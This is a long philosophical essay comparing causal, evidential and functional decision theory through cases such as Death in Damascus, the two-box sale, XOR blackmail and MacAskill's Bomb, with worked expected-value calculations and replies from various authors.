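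Schmied prefers the great commitment to global CDT, which he thinks fails when a situation takes the agent by surprise. Suppose a bet's outcome was settled from the start, and the agent first considers the bet after learning that she has lost. By her present beliefs, a disposition to pay can only cost her money, so a causal evaluation of dispositions will not favour it. The great commitment would already cover this case. A defender of global CDT could answer that the great commitment is itself a disposition, which the theory can evaluate and recommend before any surprises occur. If so, the two proposals are closer than Schmied suggests.

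The benefits of the great commitment depend on facts about the world, although Schmied calls it tautologically good. It helps only if predictors can tell who has made it, and an agent with a bad prior may commit to bad policies. It also cannot cause a better forecast if the predictor made the forecast before the agent committed. A CDT agent therefore has no reason to extend the commitment to such cases, although FDT would recommend acting as if she had. Schmied replies that this limit hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting our earlier selves in enough detail.

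One reader thought the puzzle was familiar from the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism, where the best algorithm to choose need not output the right act. Schmied disagreed because supporters of FDT and UDT make the stranger claim that the act which looks irrational on the spot is the correct one. He thinks they are right, though they do not explain why. He offers commitment theory as a starting point for discussion, not his final view, and believes that a full defence of updateless choice requires claims about metaphysics.

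Dai objected to conceding that we should make our future selves irrational before we have ruled out a more elegant account of rationality, on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that one could instead say that rationality has two facets, one concerning choice and the other commitment. Both could then be called "rational", but an agent looking at two full boxes would still need to know which facet should decide whether she takes the extra $1,000.

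## Why do causal and evidential theory each lose to some predictors?

CDT and EDT give the same advice to someone looking at two full boxes, but each also has its own difficulties. A CDT agent evaluates her acts as if the prediction would stay the same whatever she did. An EDT agent takes into account every correlation between her act and the world, including those that have nothing to do with how she decides. Critics have designed problems for each theory in which these ways of evaluating acts lead the agent to pay money and get nothing for it, or to turn down something valuable. Defenders answer that the advice is sound, or that a more careful version of the theory would not give it.

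### Death in Damascus

In 1978 Gibbard and Harper used an old story to pose a problem for CDT. Death meets a man in Damascus and warns that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, as Death had expected. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly, and his appointment book already lists a city for tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus for free or flee to Aleppo for $1,000. She dies if and only if she is in the listed city, and she values survival at $1,000,000.

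| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Let q be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Her journey has no effect on the appointment book, so a CDT agent values her options as follows:

Stay: $1,000,000 × (1 − q)

Flee: $1,000,000 × q − $1,000

*Can you control the past?* points out that in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever probability the agent starts with. In the Death case, the ranking depends on q, and q depends on what she expects to do, because Death is never wrong. If she is sure she will stay, q is 1, so fleeing seems to be worth $999,000 and staying nothing. If she is sure she will flee, q is 0, so staying seems to be worth $1,000,000. Neither choice is ratifiable, since each looks worse than the other once she is certain of making it.

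The two values are equal when 2,000,000 × q = 1,001,000, or q = 50.05%. Both options are then worth $499,500 by her calculation, although she knows she will die in either city. An EDT agent conditions on each act, finds that staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, and stays. An FDT agent also stays.

Gibbard and Harper accepted the instability. They held that the man will have reason to regret either choice, because he would have lived if he had gone to the other city. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this reasoning imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake just this once. A causal theorist can reply that the book is already written, just as the prediction is already made in Newcomb's problem. (An agent who suspects that she is the predictor's simulation might disagree, since her act could then cause the prediction.) But unlike in Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice here changes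 as soon as the agent intends to follow it.

### Deliberating until the advice stops changing

James Joyce proposed a way out in 2012, using a model of deliberation by Brian Skyrms. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes how it works. Suppose the agent starts 90% confident that she will stay. With the payoffs above, staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. She should not leave for Aleppo yet, because these figures are evidence about what she will do. She expects herself to choose the option with the higher expected utility, so she becomes more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. She keeps recalculating with the new probabilities, each time adjusting her confidence without jumping to certainty, until she is 50.05% confident of staying and another calculation would change nothing.

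Joyce holds that she may then go to either city. Frank Arntzenius had proposed a similar equilibrium in 2008. According to Levinstein and Soares, Arntzenius thinks CDT ultimately determines only what an agent should believe about her choice, not which acts are rational. They find this unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action.

Joyce's procedure stops the agent from endlessly changing her mind, but it does not explain why she should ever pay to flee when fleeing cannot save her. If she acts with the equilibrium probabilities, she flees 49.95% of the time and wastes $499.50 on average. A higher fare increases the waste. If fleeing costs $200,000, the equilibrium probability of staying is only 60%, so she still flees 40% of the time and wastes $80,000 on average.

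### A truly random coin

In 2014 Ahmed added an offer that could save the agent's life. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin and let it choose the city. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land, so it gives her an even chance of surviving. In the version with a $1,000 fare, her average result is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499

Without the coin, she dies and gets $0 at best. An EDT agent therefore buys it, but a CDT agent declines. To evaluate the coin, she averages her values for staying and fleeing and subtracts the dollar. The average of the two is $499,500 whatever q is, because q cancels out, so the coin is worth $499,499 to her. The better of staying and fleeing is worth at least $499,500, because the larger of two numbers is never below their average. At the equilibrium both are worth exactly $499,500, and the coin loses by its price. (Yudkowsky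 and Soares give the figure as $500,500. That is correct if we count the $1,000 she keeps by staying as a gain instead of counting the fare as a loss, and the coin still loses by $1.)

Deliberating longer does not help, since the coin looks too expensive at every value of q. The agent understands that she will have an even chance of surviving if she buys the coin and no chance if she does not, but CDT does not let her choose by those conditional probabilities. A causal theorist who has already refused to choose by them in Newcomb's problem can consistently refuse here too. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would actually turn down the coin. If they are right, the case is some evidence against the theory, since it recommends a choice that its own supporters would not make.

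Levinstein and Soares also describe a variant that they think counts against every standard version of CDT. In this variant, survival is worth $1,000 and travel to Aleppo is free. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
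| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Death always foresees where she will be, so climbing gets her $500 and the other options get her nothing. But wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so CDT forbids the climb. This example tests the principle behind two-boxing, that one should never choose a dominated act. Someone who takes both boxes because the prediction is already made has the same reason not to climb. The example may weaken their confidence in that reason, but it is not a new argument against it.

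### The psychopath button

Andy Egan's psychopath button (2007) raises a similar problem without a predictor. The agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she would much rather live with them than die. She is confident that she is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing the button cannot make her a psychopath, so CDT seems to recommend pressing it. Egan thought this was clearly the wrong choice.

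Joyce discussed a similar case in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him −30, and not shooting 0. A brain lesion that 20% of people have makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit.

If L is the agent's probability that she has the lesion, shooting has a causal expected utility of 10 − 40 × L. A CDT agent who sets L to the population rate of 20% calculates a utility of 2 and shoots. But 16% of people have the lesion and shoot, while 8% shoot without having it. Two-thirds of shooters therefore miss, and the average result of shooting is about −16.7, so an EDT agent does not shoot.

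A CDT agent who deliberates in Joyce's way becomes less inclined to shoot as she grows more confident that she will. She reaches equilibrium when L is 25% and shooting is worth 0. With these figures, she is then about 32% likely to shoot, which costs her about 5.4 on average. (Levinstein and Soares say that she shoots 25% of the time however strong the correlation is. But 25% is the equilibrium probability of the lesion, and it is also the probability of shooting when the two go together perfectly. In that case she loses 7.5 on average.)

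In the button case, dying is so bad that the deliberating agent ends up very unlikely to press. Levinstein and Soares think this version of CDT comes close to the right answer, though the agent may still press occasionally. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against CDT, so they refute it only if Newcomb's problem already does. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* likewise concludes that the theory needs no modification.

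Ahmed's view has some merit, because a causal theorist who holds the contents of the boxes fixed has as much reason to hold fixed whether she is a psychopath. But a two-boxer who is certain of taking both boxes still wants to take them, whereas someone who is certain of pressing the button would rather not press it. In Egan's case, unlike in Newcomb's problem, we must therefore decide which of a CDT agent's changing beliefs she should act on.

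### Two boxes for sale

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never leaves with less money than she brought. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a sale in which CDT agents lose money that they could have kept. Two boxes cost $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys therefore holds the $3 only 25% of the time, and his average loss is

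$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

An EDT agent buys nothing. A CDT agent reasons that the seller must have predicted that he would buy the first box, the second box or neither, so at least one box is full. His probabilities for the two boxes being full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. After paying, he believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

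The seller does not need to be very accurate. If she is right 51% of the time about which box he will buy, any prize between $2 and about $2.04 will attract him and still earn her a profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are at least this predictable. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

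A causal theorist can answer that people who buy nothing also miss an opportunity. The seller usually predicts that they will buy nothing and so fills both boxes. If her errors fall equally on the two boxes, each box is full 87.5% of the time for these people, and buying one would have earned them $1.625 on average. By this standard, the EDT agent forgoes more than the CDT agent loses. Two-boxers make the same reply in Newcomb's problem, and an evidentialist will reject it here for the same reason.

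Oesterheld and Conitzer's second version is harder to answer in this way. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot bind himself on Monday to buy nothing on Tuesday. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20. He is then sure to lose $0.20, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes.

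An EDT agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the problem lies in Tuesday's choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the seller could make Monday's offer to the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and beliefs and also follows CDT. She would pay too. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a wife who followed CDT would want her husband to take both boxes once the predictor had left. The causal theorist therefore cannot dismiss the objection to buying a box as evidential reasoning, because a CDT agent with the same interests would pay to prevent the purchase.

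*Frustration and Delay* describes a related problem in which a CDT agent declines free money. One of two boxes holds $1,000,000. The agent may take a box now, or take $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. The organisers have already scanned her brain to determine which box she will ultimately take. By declining the $1,000, a CDT agent foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way.

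### Which cases do the causal replies answer?

The buyer could respond to the sale by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller has filled exactly one box and cannot predict how the coin will land, this earns $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. No option is then ratifiable, meaning that none is still best for a buyer who is sure of choosing it. A buyer who is sure of tossing a coin should buy nothing, while one who is sure of buying nothing should expect both boxes to be full and buy one.

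In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer uses the beliefs he had before deliberating. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, a choice must maximise expected utility at the time of choosing. No choice in the sale does, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent. If the seller can foresee it, there is no equilibrium. Even then, Schwarz sees no appeal in buying a box, but he could understand someone who said that the norms of rationality give no verdict. On that view, paying $0.20 on Monday may be a sensible precaution against a choice on Tuesday that CDT does not recommend.

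Other replies change the theory. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* presents a revised CDT that does not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act. This version takes account of the news that an act would make things worse, but ignores news about how good things already are. The measure of loss described earlier, which Gallow's two-boxer proposed, has a similar aim. In Death in Damascus, people who stay would have gained $999,000 by fleeing, and people who flee would have gained $1,001,000 by staying. Staying has the smaller loss, so the measure recommends it. In the sale, however, people who buy a box would have been $0.25 better off buying nothing, while people who buy nothing would have been $1.625 better off buying a box, so the measure favours buying.

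Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that the buyer might use several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. For each box, one of these distributions makes that box probably empty, so he buys neither. This version of CDT still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because it never chooses a dominated act. With a wide enough range of probabilities, it gives the answers that critics of CDT wanted in the other cases. For example, it chooses the random coin over staying in Damascus or fleeing, because staying is worth $0 at worst and fleeing −$1,000, while the coin is worth $499,499 wherever Death is.

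| Version of CDT | Death in Damascus | Random coin | Shooting the despot | Two-box sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses initial beliefs | Depends on those beliefs | Declines | Shoots | Buys a box |
| Allows only ratifiable choices | No choice qualifies | No choice qualifies | No choice qualifies | No choice qualifies |
| Deliberates to equilibrium | Either city | Declines | Sometimes shoots | Undecided, or no equilibrium |
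| Minimises loss | Stays | Buys the coin | Does not shoot | Buys a box |
| Judges by the worst case | Stays | Buys the coin | Does not shoot | Buys nothing |

(The entry for minimising loss in the coin case assumes that Death is equally likely to be in either city if the agent buys the coin.) The last row shows that an agent can avoid all four losses and still treat the prediction as causally independent of her choice. So the four cases count against combining the principle that supports two-boxing with a single probability distribution that shifts as the agent deliberates, but they do not refute the principle itself. Judging by the worst case causes problems in other decisions, though. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets, and a pessimist may refuse both. The pessimist also refuses to climb Olympus, since climbing is a dominated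 act.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The oldest of the standard objections to EDT has no predictor. In Skyrms's smoking lesion problem (1980), smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time, whereas people without it get cancer 1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. If smokers have the lesion and non-smokers do not, EDT gives these values:

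Smoke: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, and EDT recommends refraining. Refraining has the higher conditional expectation even if the lesion is just over 0.1 percentage points more common among smokers than among non-smokers. But refraining does not prevent cancer, so the agent seems to give up $1,000 just to get good news. Lewis called this an irrational policy of managing the news.

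Ellery Eells answered with the tickle defence. The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and an agent can notice this desire (the "tickle") before she chooses. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Suppose the desire convinces her that she has the lesion. Smoking is then worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, so EDT recommends smoking.

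The defence requires an agent who knows her own desires. Skyrms's problem rules this out, because an agent who noticed her craving would know whether she had the lesion. Eells thought this made the problem unrealistic, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They add that the EDT agent in the problem has false beliefs. If she lives among other EDT agents, none of them smokes, so smoking and the lesion cannot be correlated. For the correlation to hold, she must live among people who decide differently from her and not know it. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning the example, even though FDT gives the answer they want in it. The example is therefore weak evidence against EDT.

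A developed version of the defence would also bring EDT closer to CDT. If an agent can always learn enough about herself that her act stops being evidence, EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper thought consistency required this, because they saw the smoking and Newcomb problems as alike. However, a CDT agent would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but she would not bind herself to refrain from smoking, because this would not prevent cancer at any stage. So the two problems differ even under CDT, though the difference is irrelevant to CDT's recommendation once the prediction has been made. Under FDT the difference remains relevant, because a predictor models the agent's decision and a lesion does not.

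### The cosmic ray

Yudkowsky and Soares constructed a case in which the agent can know her own desires. She can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. If she took the $100, a ray would be the most likely explanation, so the conditional value of taking $100 is close to $100 − $1,000 = −$900. She therefore takes the $1, as she expected.

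A CDT agent takes the $100 because doing so cannot cause a ray to strike. The correlation between taking the $100 and being struck comes entirely from the EDT agent's confidence that she will take the $1. If she had instead been almost certain that she would take the $100, taking the $1 would have been evidence of a strike, and EDT would have recommended the $100.

An evidentialist can ask how she came to be so confident that she would take the smaller sum. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. EDT then recommends the $1 only if she gave herself less than about nine chances in a million of taking the $100 when no ray interferes. Nobody would normally start out with such a belief, but nothing in EDT makes the belief irrational, and her behaviour confirms that belief. The example shows that EDT needs to restrict what agents may believe about their own choices. Since it involves no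 predictor, it doesn't depend on any disputed view of predictions.

### XOR blackmail

The most direct counterpart to the two-box sale is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein described in 2015. (XOR is the logical operation "exactly one of the two".) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

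- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. An agent who receives it can infer that she has no termites if she pays and has termites if she refuses. EDT therefore recommends paying, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. But paying does not remove termites. Let p be the probability, before any letter arrives, that the house has termites.

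| | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | p × $1,000,000 |

Both kinds of agent have termites equally often. People who would pay lose an extra (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, which is $900 if p is 10%. (Levinstein and Soares also charge them $1,000 when they have termites, although no letter arrives in that case. Refusing comes out ahead either way.)

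The tickle defence doesn't help here. An EDT agent who knows all her own desires still pays, because the letter links her payment to the state of her house whatever her motives are. Ratification doesn't help either, since paying still looks best to her when she is sure she will pay. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero and so cannot evaluate it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Joyce's remark that EDT can hardly be correct if it succeeds only when someone has already convinced the agent that she will choose well.

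An evidentialist can still defend paying. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The average in the table includes people who never received it, and someone holding the letter knows that she is not one of them. EDT and CDT both ignore people whose situation the agent knows she is not in when they recommend taking both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The correlation also follows from the predictor's rule, so it is not an accident of her local population.

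EDT does recommend committing in advance to refuse, which may seem to count against paying later. Oesterheld and Conitzer list XOR blackmail among the problems in which EDT changes its advice over time, and think that an evidentialist can justify at least some such changes. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she can point out that she has now seen the boxes. A similar defence is available for blackmail. A plan to pay is no evidence about termites before the letter comes, but once it has come, paying shows that she has none. She has learned something in between, so changing her mind is not obviously inconsistent.

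This defence explains why EDT's advice changes, but a critic can still ask why the agent should pay for evidence about something she cannot affect. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. A CDT agent treats the letter and the termites as fixed. An FDT agent reasons that a different decision might have changed whether the letter came, but not whether the house has termites. The two theories differ on whether Newcomb's prediction depends on the choice, so a critic can object to paying on either view of predictions. But the objection assumes that evidence about an outcome is a reason to act only if the outcome depends on the act in more than an evidential sense, and a committed evidentialist denies this.

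### Advice that changes over time

The two-box sale and XOR blackmail both involve an agent who would pay beforehand to prevent her later choice. A causal theorist can usually defend such a change of preference, as an evidentialist can. For example, CDT stops recommending a commitment to one-boxing once Newcomb's predictor has acted, because the agent can no longer influence the box's contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this explanation but point out that it doesn't apply to the sale, where the prediction has already been made on Monday and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes before Tuesday. His valuation changes only because a future choice has become a present one.

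The sale therefore seems a more serious problem for orthodox CDT than blackmail is for EDT, although Schwarz's version of CDT may avoid it. This does not show that EDT is correct, since an agent can have a consistent reason to pay the blackmailer and still be wrong to pay.

Some philosophers have tried to keep EDT while removing the correlations that lead to bad recommendations. *Egan and Agents* starts from Egan's claim that both theories have counterexamples and proposes a test for when EDT would mislead an agent. If it would, she replaces her actual conditional probabilities with fictitious ones that are equal for every act. In the smoking problem, cancer would then be equally probable whether or not she smoked, so she would smoke. But the test also counts EDT as misleading in Newcomb cases, where many evidentialists think an agent should act on the correlation.

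## Do the counterexamples to functional decision theory succeed?

FDT avoids several of the losses just described. Critics have responded with problems in which they think FDT does at least as badly as its rivals.

Critics object to two parts of functional decision theory (FDT), and one could accept either part without the other. FDT tells an agent to choose without conditioning on what she has observed, and William MacAskill's Bomb case shows how much this can harm her. FDT also treats a forecast as dependent on her choice only if the forecaster models how she decides. Critics say that nobody has drawn a clear line between such forecasts and those that merely correlate with her choice.

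### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent has a happy life and is the last person in the universe. She knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again, so she has no reputation to protect.

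Once the agent has seen the bomb, taking Right costs her $100, while taking Left would kill her. CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and the left box would be empty.

Ex ante, Left is the better policy. Let D be the value she places on not burning to death, in dollars. The average losses are:

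Policy of taking Left: D × 10^−24

Policy of taking Right: almost exactly $100

Left is therefore the better policy if D is less than $10^26, which is $100 divided by the error rate. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left costs her $10^−17 on average.

MacAskill thinks FDT violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and how much utility each act would give her, should take the act that gives her the most. He argues that she does not need a theory of expected utility for this, because nothing is uncertain. If one objects that nobody is completely certain, he thinks a similar principle would hold for near-certainty. He considers FDT's advice in Bomb less plausible than any advice that CDT or EDT gives.

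Several readers of MacAskill's essay replied that the principle is too strong. Parfit's hitchhiker violates it if he pays the driver, because by then he is safely in the city and knows that paying will only cost him money. So does anyone who keeps a promise only because it would have been good to be bound by it. Another reader described someone who refuses to say whether he has committed a crime. If he wants his silence to reveal nothing, he has to stay silent even when he is innocent and would do better to say so.

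MacAskill can accept these consequences, since he already holds that the hitchhiker acts irrationally out of a rational disposition. But the principle then adds little to the case against FDT. CDT and EDT satisfy it because they evaluate acts given what the agent has seen, and FDT's supporters reject that way of evaluating acts. The objection also applies to every updateless theory, however it treats predictions, but not to updateful FDT, which recommends taking Right.

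Bomb is forceful because taking Left seems much crazier than paying the driver, but this may be partly due to the stakes. A reader compared the case to a button that pays you $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. He thought most people would refuse to press it, although they take larger risks for less. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. With an error rate of 1%, the policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and the policy of taking Right costs $99. An unlucky agent who sees the fine in Left still loses $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right, so Guaranteed Payoffs still forbids taking Left. If Left now seems less crazy, then the principle does not fully explain our reaction to the bomb.

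Another reader thought the agent should suspect she has been misinformed about the predictor, which can change what FDT recommends. Suppose she initially thinks there is some chance that whoever prepared the boxes puts a bomb in Left regardless of what she would do. If she values her life at $10 million and this chance is above one in 100,000, the policy of taking Left costs more than $100 on average, so FDT recommends Right. FDT therefore recommends Left only to someone who starts out extremely confident in the setup. That makes the case less relevant to real decisions, but a theory can still be wrong about an unrealistic case.

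### A bad outcome that is not rare

Demski's comparison with an unlucky gambler, mentioned earlier, was a reply to Bomb. He thinks the advice looks bad only because MacAskill describes the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy fails. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the rarity doesn't matter when the agent knows she is in the rare case.

He also offers an example in which the bad outcome is common. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates the agent to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He wakes her if and only if he predicts that she would. Let waking be worth W and let cutting off the leg cost L. The expected values are:

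Policy of cutting off the leg: 0.999 × (W − L)

Policy of keeping it: 0.001 × W

FDT recommends cutting off the leg as long as L is less than about 99.9% of W. Agents who follow this policy nearly always wake up, and each of them later loses a leg. They can't blame the loss on bad luck alone, as an agent with a bomb in front of her can.

A defender of FDT can still say that these agents are glad to be awake, and that almost nobody who would keep the leg ever wakes. People who think the hitchhiker should pay the $1,000 make the same argument. In both cases, the agent gives something up after receiving a much larger benefit, which she probably would not have received if she had been unwilling to do so. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay but this agent should keep her leg needs to explain the difference. The example therefore seems more useful than Bomb for testing whether people really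 accept updateless reasoning.

### What did the simulated agent see?

MacAskill says that the predictor simulated the agent, but not whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. Dai pointed out in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this detail can change UDT's recommendation. An agent who sees no bomb should take Left, which is then free and safe. Her policy must also specify what to do if she sees one.

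| Policy | Average loss if the simulation saw an empty box | Average loss if the simulation saw a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left even if it holds a bomb | D × 10^−24 | D × 10^−24 |
| Take Left only if it is empty | $100 × 10^−24 | About $100 |

Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty box. Both policies take Left when the box is empty, so the predictor expects Left regardless of what the agent would do if she saw a bomb. If she does see one, the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT recommends paying $100 to take Right, so on this reading Bomb is not a counterexample.

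If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent's response to the bomb determines whether the predictor puts one in Left, and UDT recommends Left. Schmied removes the ambiguity by stating that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. MacAskill's objection still applies to this version.

A predictor might instead try to forecast what the agent will do after reading the note. But an agent can decide to do the opposite of whatever the note says, and then no truthful note can report a correct prediction. A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, worked out that a predictor who errs at most once in 10^24 cases can therefore leave such an agent a truthful note at most once in 10^24 cases. The agent's response to a note then barely affects the prediction, and in this reader's model the best policy is to take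 Left without a note and Right if a reliable note reports a bomb.

So a critic who wants to use Bomb against FDT has to specify a prediction of the agent's response to the bomb. Schmied's version shows that this is easy to do. Dai's question therefore rules out some versions of Bomb as counterexamples to FDT, but not Schmied's.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

The August 2025 post accepts that FDT recommends Left but denies that the agent who takes Left knows for certain that she will burn. It argues that the simulated agent must observe the same relevant things as the real one, since otherwise she might decide differently. The agent who sees the bomb therefore cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking Left leads the predictor to leave the box empty, and nobody burns.

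The post illustrates this with two identical white rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide which room the agent sleeps in, and gives her a pill that makes her forget what happened just before. When she wakes, Omega offers her a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so she should take it. The post argues that it makes no sense to ask what she should do if the coin landed tails, because she cannot know that it did. It argues that MacAskill makes the same mistake about the bomb.

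The post then applies this to counterfactual mugging, a well-known problem in which the agent does seem to know how the coin landed. Omega tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. If Omega predicts this by simulating her, she may be in the simulation, hearing the request after the coin actually landed heads. Paying is then worth the same $4,950 on average.

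This reply depends on how the predictor works. One reader changed Bomb so that the predictor carefully analyses the agent's brain instead of simulating her. FDT's recommendation seems to stay the same, but the agent no longer has a particular reason to think she might be a simulation. A reader of MacAskill's essay had suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would itself be conscious. If so, analysing her brain might be no different from simulating her, but FDT does not require this substantial claim about consciousness.

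Even with a simulation, the argument may not persuade anyone who was going to take Right. Suppose the simulated agent always sees the bomb. An agent who would take Left then almost never sees a bomb outside the simulation, so when she sees one she can be nearly certain that she is not real, which supports taking Left. An agent who would take Right sees the bomb twice, once in the simulation and once in reality. If she gives these equal weight, she has a 50% chance of being real. Even if she cares about the real person as much as about herself, taking Left would mean a 50% chance of death to save $100, so by ordinary causal reasoning she should take Right.

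Some supporters of FDT reject the question of whether the agent is the real person or the simulation. *Notes on Can you control the past* says that if an algorithm runs in several places, no further fact determines which instance is really you. The post of August 2025 similarly says that the agent is both, at different times, and must decide for both. This view supports choosing Left if the agent cares equally about what happens to every instance.

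Dai thought that humans might not have such values. A selfish person who sees the bomb could reason that if she is a simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, since the simulation will end as soon as she chooses. If she is real, taking Left will burn her, so she should take Right. UDT cannot represent these preferences, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and such a history doesn't specify which person in it is "me". Dai considered this a problem for applying UDT to humans, but not for designing AI systems, because he saw no good reason to give them selfish values of this kind.

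### Does evaluating the policy answer the question?

Demski's reply to Bomb does not require the agent to doubt that she is real. He holds that a decision problem must specify how agents come to be in it. In Bomb, agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb there, so he concludes that we should judge the choice by the probabilities given in the problem. According to Demski, MacAskill describes the problem from the perspective of someone who has already updated, and UDT in a sense changes the problem by going back to the prior.

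This reply uses only details that MacAskill includes in the case. He mentions the predictor, her method and her error rate, and without them nobody would think of taking Left. But he asks what the agent should do once she knows that she is in the unlucky situation, and Demski answers by identifying the policy that does best across all the situations the agent might have been in. That settles MacAskill's question only if the best policy also determines the right act in every situation it covers. Demski believes it does, but defenders of CDT or EDT deny this, and Bomb gives them an especially vivid reason to do so.

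*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post, tries to make the advice less surprising by treating the predictor as another player. It calls a predictor "straight" if she forecasts what will happen and does not visibly change the agent's situation in response. Newcomb's original predictor is straight. A "counterfactual" predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The predictor in Bomb must be counterfactual for her note to be informative, because she has to forecast how the agent would respond to a bomb that she may not put there.

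The post compares this predictor to a criminal who encrypts a company's data and demands $100. The attack leaves him worse off if the company refuses to pay, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company known to refuse is almost always safe. Once in a trillion trillion times he makes a mistake, and the company loses its data because it still refuses to pay. The only new assumption is that a refusal hurts the criminal, which gives him a reason to spare companies that would refuse.

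This comparison shows that policies like taking Left are familiar from disputes about threats, but game theorists do not simply endorse them. Demski notes that UDT drops the requirement of subgame optimality, which says that a plan must remain optimal in every situation it might lead to. Game theorists often impose this requirement to exclude threats that a player would not want to carry out. In Bomb, the requirement supports taking Right. According to the post, game theorists have long disputed whether to honour a commitment that no longer benefits the person who made it. Its author thinks that critics judge the single branch in which the bomb is present while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" does not settle which side is correct.

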